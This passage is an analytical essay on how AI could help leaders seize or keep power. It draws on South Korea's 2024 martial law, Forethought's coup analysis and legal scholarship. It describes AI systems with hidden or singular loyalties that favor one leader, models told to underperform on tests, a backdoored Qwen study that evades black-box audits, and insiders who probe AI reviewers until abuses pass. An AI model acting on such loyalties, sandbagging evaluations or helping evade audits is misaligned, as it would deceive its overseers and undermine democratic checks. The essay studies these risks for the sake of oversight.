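The resisters were less heroic than the table suggests, and some facts are disputed. Won lists the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, among those who resisted, because he did not arrest lawmakers. But he sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly, and in December 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office for obstructing the vote and helping soldiers seize two election commission offices, Newsday (2025) reported. One general testified that Yoon had told him to drag people out of the Assembly, but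 the defense minister denied this. Another general recanted similar testimony in December 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *Ex-military commander recants testimony on Yoon's alleged order to arrest lawmakers* (2025).

Even Colonel Cho, the best-known of the resisters, faces trial for taking part in the insurrection. A special prosecutor indicted him in August 2026, Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reported. He had told units to bring batons and move toward the Assembly, and he did not withdraw them at once when ordered to remove lawmakers. His lawyers say he took the deployment for an unannounced drill and deliberately kept his troops back. An earlier special prosecutor had judged his response passive or a refusal, and did not charge him.

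Refusal was only one reason martial law failed. Crowds gathered outside the Assembly, lawmakers climbed its fence, and the operation was poorly prepared. Still, the delays mattered because lawmakers needed only a few hours. Most of the people who caused the delays could do so by hesitating, asking a question or working slowly, without openly defying the president.

The courts have since given officials a reason to hesitate before joining another coup attempt. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and an appeals court is due to rule in January 2027. His seven-year sentence for obstructing his own arrest is final, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). A soldier who expects a coup to fail has to consider prison as well as his conscience. An AI system has no fear of punishment unless its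 developers build in some equivalent.

### The argument about singular loyalty

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for willing helpers. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report also covers AI with hidden loyalties and AI that only a few people can use, but its argument about officials concerns singular loyalty, which is an AI system's open design to obey one leader above the law or the institution it serves. The argument has five steps:

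1. Leaders depend on many people, some of whom will refuse orders they consider illegal or wrong.
2. AI becomes able to do these people's work.
3. Armies and governments replace many of them with AI.
4. Some of the AI systems put the leader's orders above the law.
5. The leader can then carry out orders that human staff would have blocked.

A partly automated army might be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening. Rivalry with other countries gives armies a reason to automate quickly, and governments may want to replace officials with AI to get cheaper services or more obedient staff.

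The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Forethought itself expects strong pressure to make government AI follow the law, especially in the military. But a head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces and so has a defensible reason to demand obedience. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots then obey some illegal orders, although nobody intended to build them for a coup.

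If the leader seizes power, the same AI helps her keep it. Strikes hurt a government because it needs the strikers' work, but AI could do that work instead. She could also do without the people who helped her, who in an ordinary dictatorship might later turn on her.

Forethought warns that replacing staff with loyal AI would be especially worrying in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Suppose a commission uses AI to compare the signatures on mail ballots with those on file, and the president's office controls its instructions. The office could have the AI apply a slightly stricter standard in opposition districts and reject several thousand valid ballots. Dozens of human staff would have to apply the same double standard, and any of them could expose it. If AI does the work, one person could change the instructions, and a public that still trusted the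 commission would accept the result.

### Which steps need much more advanced AI

In April 2025 Forethought said all of this depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Its report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Hadshar repeated the point in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, saying that if AI stopped improving, she would worry about moderate concentrations of power but not very much about extreme ones.

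Some jobs in the South Korean crisis would be much harder to automate than others. Carrying struggling lawmakers out of a building would take capable robots. Finding the politicians on an arrest list mostly means searching phone records and camera footage, which takes far less advanced AI. Approving a flight through restricted airspace is a desk job, and a simple program could have let the helicopters through at 22:46. Software could also check signatures, as it already does in some American counties.

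A government could therefore lose some of its checks long before it had a robot army. Each loss would seem minor, because nobody designs an airspace desk or a signature check as a defense against coups. But a leader who had automated government offices would still have to persuade human soldiers, so Forethought's full argument depends on AI advanced enough to replace them too.

### A president with an opinion on everything

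The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who once worked at the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI available within a few years could greatly increase an American president's control of the executive branch, without robots or a coup. He thinks the main limit on presidents has been practical. Nearly 3 million civilian employees make more decisions than one person can follow, and they can misread instructions or delay carrying them out. Harry Truman predicted that when Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave orders as president, "nothing will happen."

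Rozenshtein imagines an AI model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to submit their plans to it before acting. The model could predict the president's view on matters the president had never considered, such as wetlands permits or the labeling of organic food. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of its answers and correct the model where it was wrong.

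Rozenshtein points to an early, crude step in this direction. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, an office President Trump set up to cut spending, asked federal employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Similar software could look for signs of disloyalty. Rozenshtein later said he did not know how far the department's effort got.

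In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith suggested to Rozenshtein that a president's preferences may be unstable, that officials learn things from discussion that are not in any speech, and that the government may not be competent enough to build an AI that follows the president's wishes within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely conceded the last point for the government as a whole. But he thought a model that scores asylum applications would be easy to build, and that a president could set it to reject or accept nearly everyone. He also argued that the AI only has to follow the president's wishes better than the current staff do, and that even a 10% stronger presidency would matter a great deal.

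### Whether more control makes government more accountable

This kind of control has a democratic argument in its favor. Voters elect the president but not the officials who deliberately delay the president's orders. If a president promises faster permits and they don't come, voters can't tell whether to blame the president or the staff. With full control, the president would be responsible for everything, and voters could judge accordingly. Goldsmith asked why anyone should call this dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law.

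Rozenshtein rejects the argument. He thinks Congress, the president and career officials together represent the public better than one person does, and that friction between them may help prevent tyranny. He suggests people imagine the same power in the hands of the politician they like least. Policy would also swing much further each time the presidency changed parties.

The case for presidential control is strongest for ordinary policy, where voters can punish bad results at the next election. It is much weaker for the police, the army and anyone who handles votes, because a president who controls them can affect whether that election is fair. American states run their own elections, so an AI model that steered the federal government would not count ballots, but it could decide which local officials federal prosecutors investigate. The danger is more direct in countries where the national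 government runs elections.

### How a later government could exploit auditable AI

A government could respond by making its AI easy to check, with written criteria, standard reasons and a record of every decision. The political scientist Andrew Peterson uses a mathematical model in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) to argue that this can backfire once someone else takes power.

In Peterson's model, a government sets up safeguards, then adopts AI to save money or work faster, and later loses power to a government that may want to weaken democracy. AI judgments are often uncertain, so an agency needs fixed rules for turning them into decisions. It also has too few people to review every doubtful case. If AI handles a million cases a year and staff can review 10,000, fixed rules must settle the other 99%. These rules create a stable boundary, which Peterson calls the "alignment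 surface", between actions that pass review and actions that the system flags.

His example is a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against opponents while appearing to obey the law. With human staff, the leader must persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and give matching excuses, and one of them may leak the plan. If an AI system reviews proposals instead, a few insiders can keep revising one until it passes. They might first propose auditing charities that criticize the government, which the system flags. They might then try charities with foreign donors, and finally those founded in the last five years that hold public events. The system approves this last version, and most of the charities it covers support the opposition.

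Many attempts make success likely even if each has little chance. If N is the number of attempts and p the chance that any one of them passes review, does real damage and stays in force long enough to matter, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

provided the attempts are independent. With a made-up p of 0.1%, insiders who try 50 versions at each of 20 decision points have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If they can try only five versions at each, the chance falls to about 10%.

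Peterson uses "codification" for how far an agency standardizes and records its decisions. Early codification mostly helps, because records expose officials who openly break the rules. Later rounds add less protection of this kind, since the obvious abuses are already hard to hide. But they keep making the boundary more predictable, so insiders can learn it faster and reuse what they learn in other agencies. These invented figures follow the model's pattern for a government that attempts both kinds of abuse:

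| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| Moderate | 15% | 20% | 32% |
| Heavy | 10% | 33% | 40% |

The turning point depends on how much of the government's work runs through AI, and it may not exist if clearer rules leave few gray areas to exploit. Peterson has not tested the model on real agencies, and he accepts that ordinary paperwork can also create a learnable boundary. He thinks AI makes the problem worse because one kind of system can be used for very different tasks.

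In the model, records that outsiders can inspect always reduce the risk, so he doesn't recommend keeping fewer of them. Standard criteria increase the risk when insiders can test proposals against them. Reforms usually introduce both such records and such criteria. Limits on how often insiders can test proposals, and courts that reverse abuses quickly, would reduce the risk without hiding anything from the public.

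Quiet abuse, like the subtle fraud that worried Fearon, also weakens the threat of protest, because citizens have nothing obvious to react to when an audit program has passed every official check.

### Whether law-following AI would refuse more reliably

Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so better than people, who refuse unreliably. In South Korea, one army corps stayed out after its lawyer objected, while others sent troops. An AI system would not fear a beating or losing a pension, and it could check every order against the law at any hour. It could certainly enforce a rule like the one Colonel Kim applied, that no flight gets clearance without a stated purpose.

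However, when a plan depends on many people, each of them may refuse. Suppose an illegal plan needs 20 people, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal would stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 88%. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all respond alike, so the model would need to refuse such orders 88% of the time to protect democracy equally well. This comparison overstates the protection people provide, because they often copy each other and a leader can replace them. But a leader can also replace or retrain an AI model, which changes every copy at once.

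A leader can also keep rewording an illegal order until an AI system obeys. If the system refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that it will obey at least one of 20 versions. A human officer would remember the earlier attempts and might report them. Logs that an independent body reads could provide a similar record, but only if the leader cannot switch them off.

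An AI system trained only to follow the law would still carry out the legal steps that often make up democratic backsliding. Hong did not help with the arrests, because the order made no sense to him, which is a broader test than legality. Rozenshtein adds that nobody yet quite knows how to train a model to follow the law, since lawyers disagree about what it requires.

Law-following AI could well be better than an average official at refusing a blatantly illegal order, and it would be far safer than AI that obeys every order. But it would be a weaker replacement for a staff of people who can disagree with each other, especially if the leader controls the AI's training.

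### When two people each claim to have won

A disputed election is the hardest case, because each side says that officials must by law obey its orders. After Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, the electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner. The Constitutional Council, led by an ally of Laurent Gbagbo, threw out votes from areas that had favored Ouattara and declared Gbagbo the winner, and both men took the oath of office.

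After Ivory Coast's disputed 2010 election, an AI system instructed to obey the highest court would have served Laurent Gbagbo, while one instructed to obey the electoral commission would have served Alassane Ouattara. But a rule to obey the commission would have favored Nicolás Maduro in 2024, when Venezuela's commission declared him re-elected. A rule to obey the current president until the handover favors any incumbent who refuses to leave. If the system stopped working for both sides, hospitals and pensioners might go unpaid, and a loser could cause the shutdown just by claiming victory.

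Forethought raises the problem of authorities who disagree about the law but does not claim to have solved it. As a compromise, AI could continue routine services but refuse to alter election records or use force against either side's supporters until officials from several branches of government agree. People would then make the decision, as soldiers and civil servants do now, so the government would have to keep enough staff who could do the work without AI. It would also be hard to decide whether some tasks are routine. For example, guarding the presidential palace is an everyday task, but during a dispute it protects whoever is inside.

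## Secret use of AI by a government or its suppliers

Officials can refuse an order, and they can also tell a court, a journalist or the opposition about it. If AI does their work, fewer people know enough to expose a leader who breaks the law.

### Four kinds of secret

Governments, companies and campaigns all keep secrets, and most of these do elections no harm. With AI, they may hide that a capability exists, that they are using it, what they use it for, or whom the system serves. Each kind of secret can be acceptable or not, as these invented examples show:

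| What is secret | Secrecy that voters could accept | Secrecy that defeats their consent |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | An intelligence agency hides AI that can break a hostile state's codes | A president's office hides AI that can alter voter rolls without trace |
| Someone is using it | Police with a warrant use AI to watch a fraud suspect's accounts | A popular assistant quietly argues for the incumbent |
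| What they use it for | A campaign admits using AI but not which districts it is targeting | A ministry uses its benefit-fraud software to list likely protesters |
| Whom it serves | An AI system poses as a buyer to catch arms dealers | An election office's signature checker favors the president's party |

Voters can consent to an intelligence agency without knowing its methods because they know it exists, their representatives set its powers, and judges or lawmakers with security clearance can examine its work. Secret campaign strategy needs less oversight because rivals can answer the ads once they appear. Voters cannot consent to secrecy that hides an abuse from everyone who could stop it. They also cannot consent to a secret attempt to influence them, such as an AI assistant that presents one side's case while they believe it is neutral.

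Secret oversight doesn't always solve the problem. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the US director of national intelligence whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not do so knowingly. Wyden knew otherwise, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public found out three months later, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked NSA documents.

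### Why secrecy makes a government harder to replace

An opposition party can answer an advertisement, but not a million private conversations it doesn't know about. Secret use is also hard to challenge in court, because courts usually hear cases only from people who can show that the government harmed them. In February 2013, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued could not show that the government was monitoring them.

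Secrecy also removes the public signal that, in Fearon's account, citizens need in order to act together. If a ruler uses AI in secret, a few people may suspect it, but none of them knows how many others do.

A new leader may not know to ask about a secret AI system. Harry Truman had been vice president for almost three months when Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, and nobody had told him that the country was building an atomic bomb. The secretary of war gave him a full briefing 13 days after he took office. Truman found out because officials who knew the secret stayed in their jobs and wanted him to know. If five aides secretly run an AI system and leave with the defeated incumbent, nobody may be left to tell her successor that it exists.

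### Fewer people, fewer leaks

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought argues that a small group could use AI to develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. A simple calculation shows how much the number of people could matter. If n people know a secret and each leaks it with an independent chance q in any year, then

chance that the secret survives t years = (1 − q)^(n × t).

The table uses a made-up q of 2%:

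| People who know | Secret survives one year | Secret survives a four-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 67% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 67% |
| 1 | 98% | 92% |

On these figures, a plan that needs 100 people will almost certainly become public before the next election, but one that needs five will probably stay secret until then.

The risk of a secret getting out depends as much on how likely each person is to leak it as on how many people know it. A hundred people who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking keep a secret about as well as five who each have a 2% chance. By 1945 about 9,000 people worked for Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center, and the British public did not learn of its success against German ciphers until the 1970s. Most of the staff thought the secrecy was right. One of them, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union, but a leak to a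 foreign power does not inform voters.

People's decisions to leak are also not independent. A leader picks her aides for loyalty, and they all face the same punishments. Suppose that in half of all cases nobody would ever leak, and in the other half each person has a 4% chance of leaking in a year. The average is still 2%, but 100 people would keep the secret for a year 51% of the time instead of 13%, while the figure for five people hardly changes. AI would then give a conspirator less of an advantage, because large groups were already better at keeping secrets than the simple formula suggests.

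Outsiders may also discover the secret, and cutting the number of insiders does not reduce that risk. If journalists, auditors or foreign spies have an independent 30% chance of exposing it each year, the five-person secret has only a 16% chance of lasting a four-year term.

AI can also leave more evidence than people do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that AI systems write out their reasoning and automatically create records, which other AI systems can search for suspicious behavior. So even if AI lets five people carry out a plan that 100 people once had to know about, they could still leave a full record of it. That record helps voters only if someone outside the group can read it, so proposals for overseeing government AI usually include rules on logging.

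### How exclusive access could arise

Exclusive access means one person or a small group controls AI capabilities that rivals and overseers lack. Forethought expects such gaps in access to develop both between AI companies and within them. The cost of training the best models keeps rising, so fewer companies may be able to afford it. If AI takes over AI research, the first company to automate its research could pull far ahead. A government might also merge the leading companies into one national project to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states.

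Employees at AI companies already use new models months before the public does. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good safety reasons to restrict access further. But a chief executive could demand an exemption to work faster, and a head of state could demand one in the name of national security. Once AI does the research, a company may also no longer need the researchers who would have seen what its models can do.

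The people with access could then hide how capable their AI is. In April 2025, Forethought noted that no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. Leaders might also instruct a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

Competition between AI companies reduces these risks, because a leader can't gain much by controlling one company if several others have similar models. Forethought agrees that broad access would let different groups keep each other in check. A short lead over rival models could still matter during an election, because persuasion works best in the last few weeks.

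### How an AI system could become secretly loyal

A secretly loyal AI system appears to work for its user or owner but has a hidden disposition to serve someone else. Secret loyalty affects tools that everyone uses, whereas exclusive access gives a leader a tool that others lack. In the table's signature checker example, the election office's staff could see that the system was in use and what it was for, and still not know that it favored one party.

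In 2025 Forethought judged that building such a loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed would be very difficult, because the work would take many skilled people. It could become easier if AI systems do the development work, because an executive could then have them add the loyalty without telling any employee. It could also become easier if each generation of AI passes the loyalty on to the next, because a government might then test a system only after the loyalty had been in place for years.

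Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk, ahead of incumbents, because they control how the systems are made. A supplier could therefore gain power over a government that believes it controls its own AI.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, has written a scenario of this kind. In it, the head of the leading AI company fears that the government will take over the company. AI already does most of the company's research, and he has a version without safeguards that keeps no record of his conversations with it. On the pretext of investigating spies, he persuades a few compliant employees to give him extra access. Copies of the AI then retrain the company's models to secretly serve him while seeming to follow their published rules.

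The government later puts a committee in charge of the AI and removes his special access, which he no longer needs. Rival companies audit the models and find nothing. Nearly every ambitious politician now takes advice from the AI, but his allies get slightly better advice, and social media feeds slightly favor him. A politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him an adviser, and he gradually becomes the real ruler.

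In this story, voters still choose the president and the losers still leave office, but power now belongs to someone voters cannot remove.

The story depends on four assumptions: developers can give AI the goals they intend, outsiders can't reliably check those goals, one company is far ahead, and its head wants power. The writers acknowledge a tension between the first two, because if the company head can't check the AI's goals either, he can't be sure it is loyal to him. Members of the project put the chance that a company head uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided AI itself does not take over. These are guesses, and they also cover routes to dictatorship other than the one in the story.

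### Whether people would notice

Some readers of the scenario objected that the AI's small interventions achieve too much. One doubted that slightly biasing the media and sabotaging opponents in minor ways could multiply the odds of success by more than ten. If the company head had a 1 in 1,000 chance without such help, he would still have only about a 1 in 100 chance with it. The reader suspected that TikTok could not have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power a few years ago by adjusting what people saw. Many groups compete for power, and the losers would realize that something was wrong if the balance shifted sharply. The plotter would then have to manipulate people fairly openly and discredit anyone who complained, which is much riskier.

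Another reader saw plenty of research on nudging large groups but no evidence that AI could get a particular person to take a particular action, such as appointing an adviser.

The scenario's defenders replied that the company head starts out rich and prestigious, and that his AI works as millions of coordinated copies, each of which might need only the political skill of the best humans. The first critic conceded that AI far better at politics than any human would probably succeed. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much political skill AI can acquire, and how much that skill can achieve against others competing for the same power.

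The evidence on current AI favors the critics. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed people's views. But they tested one chatbot on one subject, and did not examine what happens if the same AI also advises both candidates. A small bias in advice to a few powerful people might matter more than a small bias in conversations with millions of voters, and opinion polls would not detect it.

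### Testing for hidden loyalties

Auditors who question an AI may also fail to find a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three versions of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to favor a particular politician. Under narrow conditions, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions on the politician's behalf, but otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

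The researchers then ran black-box audits, in which testers can question a model but not look inside it. They gave the testers five levels of background knowledge. Testers who did not know which politician the models served could hardly tell them from normal ones. Knowing the politician's name helped, but detection rates remained low.

Checking the training data worked better. It found examples that taught the loyalty even when they made up a small share of the data, although false alarms became a bigger problem as that share fell. The model still had the loyalty at the lowest share tested, about 3%.

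These models were small, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how easily someone could hide a loyalty in a leading commercial system. They suggest that a government should not rely on chatting with a system before buying it, and should ask to inspect the training data. Auditors can also make a short list of people a hidden loyalty would be likely to benefit, starting with the incumbent and the head of the supplier. The list would help only modestly, and the supplier might leave the incriminating examples out of the data it hands over.

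### What the Grok episode revealed

After Grok made unprompted claims about South Africa in May 2025, its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization and against company policy. xAI did not name the person. It then began publishing Grok's instructions.

If xAI's account is right, someone could change what a widely used chatbot told people about politics without the company's approval. Users could see that Grok was pushing a claim, but not who wanted it to or why. Published instructions help only if the company really uses them, and they don't reveal a slant that comes from training.

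The episode is not evidence of a secret loyalty or of a government's involvement, and nobody has shown that it changed any votes. People noticed it within hours because it was clumsy. A subtler attempt might not have become public, so the lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none.

### Early government access to new models

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2, 2026. It invites AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The NSA director decides which models qualify, based partly on classified tests of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The government also helps choose the trusted partners.

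The order makes review voluntary and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft had a 90-day window, and some people feared that voluntary review would become licensing in practice. OpenAI agreed within days to take part. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that Google said in July it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6.

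The public therefore knows that early access exists, but has not been given its rules. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House finished the rules around August 1 and would not disclose their contents or who had seen them. According to the AI Now Institute, the companies taking part, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would learn the details. Within days, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited several people briefed on White House meetings who said that the rules left out open models. The simple calculation would predict such a quick leak, because many organizations shared the secret.

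The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the rules in August and sued on September 1. The executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* on the group's behalf. On October 30, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

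- The rules themselves run to seven pages, dated July 31. The government withheld them partly on national security grounds.
- Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The first dates from June 25, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the rules.
- For the legal authority behind the rules, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May, and withheld that too.

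No court had ruled on these refusals by early November. Some may be justified, since a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help foreign spies. It is harder to see why the public can't know the legal basis for the program.

None of these documents shows that anyone used early access to influence an election. The order concerns cybersecurity, and its tests measure hacking ability, so it might not cover a model whose only unusual skill was persuasion. Thirty days of early access is also far from exclusive access, because the developer's staff have the model too and other users soon get it. However, as Just Security noted, the order does not expressly state what the 30 days are for. The order provides for limits on how the government may use the models, but outsiders can't tell what those limits are without the rules.

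### Classified use and deleted records

The government reveals less about its military and intelligence use of AI. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells these agencies to adopt AI faster. It forbids them to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and it holds commanders and agency heads responsible. It calls for a classified annex, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and does not mention elections or a change of government. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accused the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

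The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An army can't let a company switch off its equipment in the middle of a war. The rule also makes it harder for a supplier to add a secret loyalty after delivery, though not before. But it prevents a supplier that discovers an illegal use from stopping it by shutting the system down.

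The supplier may not discover secret use of its AI. Forethought writes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep the questions it receives or the answers its models give. Businesses ask for the same terms to protect trade secrets and customers' privacy, so these terms are not suspicious in themselves. Forethought does not name any such contracts. An agency can still keep its own records under these terms.

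Forethought also cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and to help choose targets in Iran. If the reports are right, classified use of AI can become public after the event. The reports concern operations abroad, where secrecy has an obvious military purpose, and are not evidence about elections at home.

Even routine government use of AI can be hard to find out about. In September 2026, the news organization The War Horse sued the Defense Department for refusing to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026). If the AI's supplier keeps no records, the department's files may be the only evidence of what the AI did, and if officials delete them before a handover, a new president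 could be unable to find out.

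## When an incumbent would refuse to give up the technology

An incumbent who leaves office hands over control of the government's AI, army and tax records. If the AI is powerful enough, she may want to keep both the AI and the office. She could do this by winning every election, or by losing one and refusing to leave.

### Winning every election, or losing one and staying

Forethought describes the first route in a scenario of an executive coup. A head of state puts all of the country's most advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security. He gains exclusive access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis, and his party starts winning landslides. He uses AI to watch the population and to pick which opponents to take to court. He launches a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims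 emergency powers. Eventually, with enough influence over public opinion and few people left who can check him, he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own.

This leader never loses an election, so he never has to refuse to accept defeat. Citizens who would protest against a stolen election don't see one, and by the time he dissolves the legislature, it is too late to stop him.

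The landslides would take much stronger persuasion than anyone has measured, so a government could have AI that is extremely useful for governing and still lose an election.

Refusal matters most at the stage when AI can help an incumbent hold power after a defeat but can't win her enough votes to avoid one. She then has both a reason to refuse and a means of doing so. If AI could win her the votes, she would have no defeat to reject, and if it couldn't help her hold power, she would be in the same position as any other losing incumbent, and most of them leave.

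This stage could arrive before AI can win landslides for an incumbent. Holding power depends partly on surveillance, administration and hacking, and AI may become good at these without anyone building it for a coup. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, gave the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic trained to be a good software engineer and which turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. An incumbent whom most of the country wants gone would still need soldiers, or machines that could replace them, to stay in power.

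### A simple condition for refusal

Suppose that keeping power is worth W to a defeated incumbent and that leaving office is worth L. If she refuses to leave and fails, she loses C, perhaps because she goes to prison. Let s be her chance of success. On average, refusing is worth s × W − (1 − s) × C. It pays if this is more than L, which means that

s > (L + C) / (W + C).

The table applies the condition to made-up numbers. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure these values for a real leader.

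| Situation | W | C | L | Refusal pays if her chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 100 | 100 | 40 | 70% |
| AI makes power worth twice as much | 200 | 100 | 40 | 47% |
| She also fears what her successor will do | 200 | 100 | 10 | 37% |

AI could also raise s, the chance of success. If s rose from 30% to 50%, an incumbent in the first row would still leave, but one in the second or third row would now refuse.

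If AI makes office more valuable, it also makes leaving more valuable, because the incumbent might later return. The second row leaves this out. Suppose that life in opposition is worth 10 in itself and that the incumbent has a 30% chance of returning. Without AI, leaving is worth 10 + 30% × 100 = 40, as in the first row. With AI, it is worth 10 + 30% × 200 = 70, and the threshold is 57% instead of 47%. But if her successor could use the same AI to keep her out for good, leaving would be worth only 10, and the threshold would fall to 37%. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether she expects her successor to give up the AI in turn.

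An incumbent who would be ashamed to rule illegally gets less out of keeping power. If that lowers W to 40 or less in the first row, refusing is never better for her than leaving, even if it is certain to succeed. The formula treats refusal as a single gamble, but a real incumbent can refuse for a few weeks, see who supports her and then bargain over the terms of her departure. Her decision depends on what she believes her chance of success is, and a leader surrounded by flatterers may greatly overestimate it.

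### What makes refusal more attractive

Six conditions push an incumbent toward refusal by changing one or more of these values.

| Condition | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her rivals lack the technology | W and s rise | She keeps the advantage only by keeping office, and opponents can't match it |
| It works without people who could refuse | s rises | Fewer officials and soldiers can stop her |
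| It would pass to a successor she fears | L falls | The successor could use it against her |
| Its use is secret | s rises | Courts, soldiers and crowds don't know what to resist |
| She is unlikely to return to office | L falls | Defeat looks permanent |
| Leaving would expose past misuse | L falls | The successor could open the files and prosecute her |

The second condition probably matters most. Even in the worst row of the earlier table, an incumbent needs a better than one-in-three chance of success. If soldiers and officials would desert her, her chance is lower than that. The first condition can change quickly. A party that can rent nearly the same AI from a company after losing an election gives up much less than one with exclusive access to its AI.

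Secrecy can also make it easier for an incumbent to leave office. She has less to fear from her successor if she is confident that her aides can delete a secret system before the handover. But if she thinks the new government will find it, she has more reason to stay. An incumbent who has already misused AI, for example by spying on her opponents in her first term, has more to lose from defeat and so has a stronger reason to misuse it again.

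### A term limit, a long handover and a sincere fear

A leader who has reached a term limit has no lawful chance of returning, so by the formula she should be more tempted to stay than a leader who can run again. Yet six of the leaders in Corrales and Stokes's study of democratic erosion left office because of term limits. One reason may be that everyone knows the departure date years in advance, including colleagues who want the leader's job. If one of those colleagues wins the election, she can also expect a friendly successor, which raises the value of leaving. The risk that she refuses to leave is greatest if a rival party wins. She might also try the first route and use AI to win a referendum that abolishes the limit.

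A long interval between the election and the handover leaves a defeated incumbent in command when she no longer needs votes. It also gives her time to change her mind, look for allies and prepare. AI could effectively lengthen this interval. Davidson told Gultasli that technology and political crises might move about ten times faster than in the past. At that speed, as much would happen in the eleven weeks between an American election and the inauguration as happens in about two years now. But the interval also gives courts time to hear disputes and opponents time to organize, and faster AI would help them too if they had access to it.

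The hardest case is an incumbent who sincerely believes that her successor would use the AI recklessly. She counts the harm to the country against leaving, so L can be negative. If L is −50 and the other values are those in the table's last row, refusing is the better choice for her whenever its chance of success is above 17%. Two of Forethought's scenarios involve people like this. In one, the head of a national AI project seizes power when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. In the other, officers stage a coup because they believe the civilian government will fatally compromise national security.

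An incumbent who sincerely believes her successor would be reckless with the AI can still be wrong, and the successor may believe the same about her. If sincerity were enough to justify staying in office, each side could justify keeping the other out. Her fear is also a better reason to take the AI away from whoever governs than to let her keep it. If recklessness is her real worry, she should be willing to place the AI under a body that neither party controls, and if she rejects that as well, she probably wants the power for herself.

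### A refusal in The Gambia, 2016–17

No incumbent has yet refused to leave office in order to keep an AI system, so the evidence comes from cases that did not involve AI. In The Gambia, Yahya Jammeh, who had taken power in a 1994 coup, accepted his election defeat and then refused to leave. *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia* (Hartmann 2017) notes that power had never changed hands through an election in the country's 50 years of independence.

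President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost the election of December 1, 2016, to Adama Barrow and conceded on television the next day. On December 5, the electoral commission corrected an error in the count. The correction cut Barrow's lead from about 9 points to less than 4 but did not change the winner. Jammeh rejected the result on December 9, and Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that he appeared to be responding to the corrected count.

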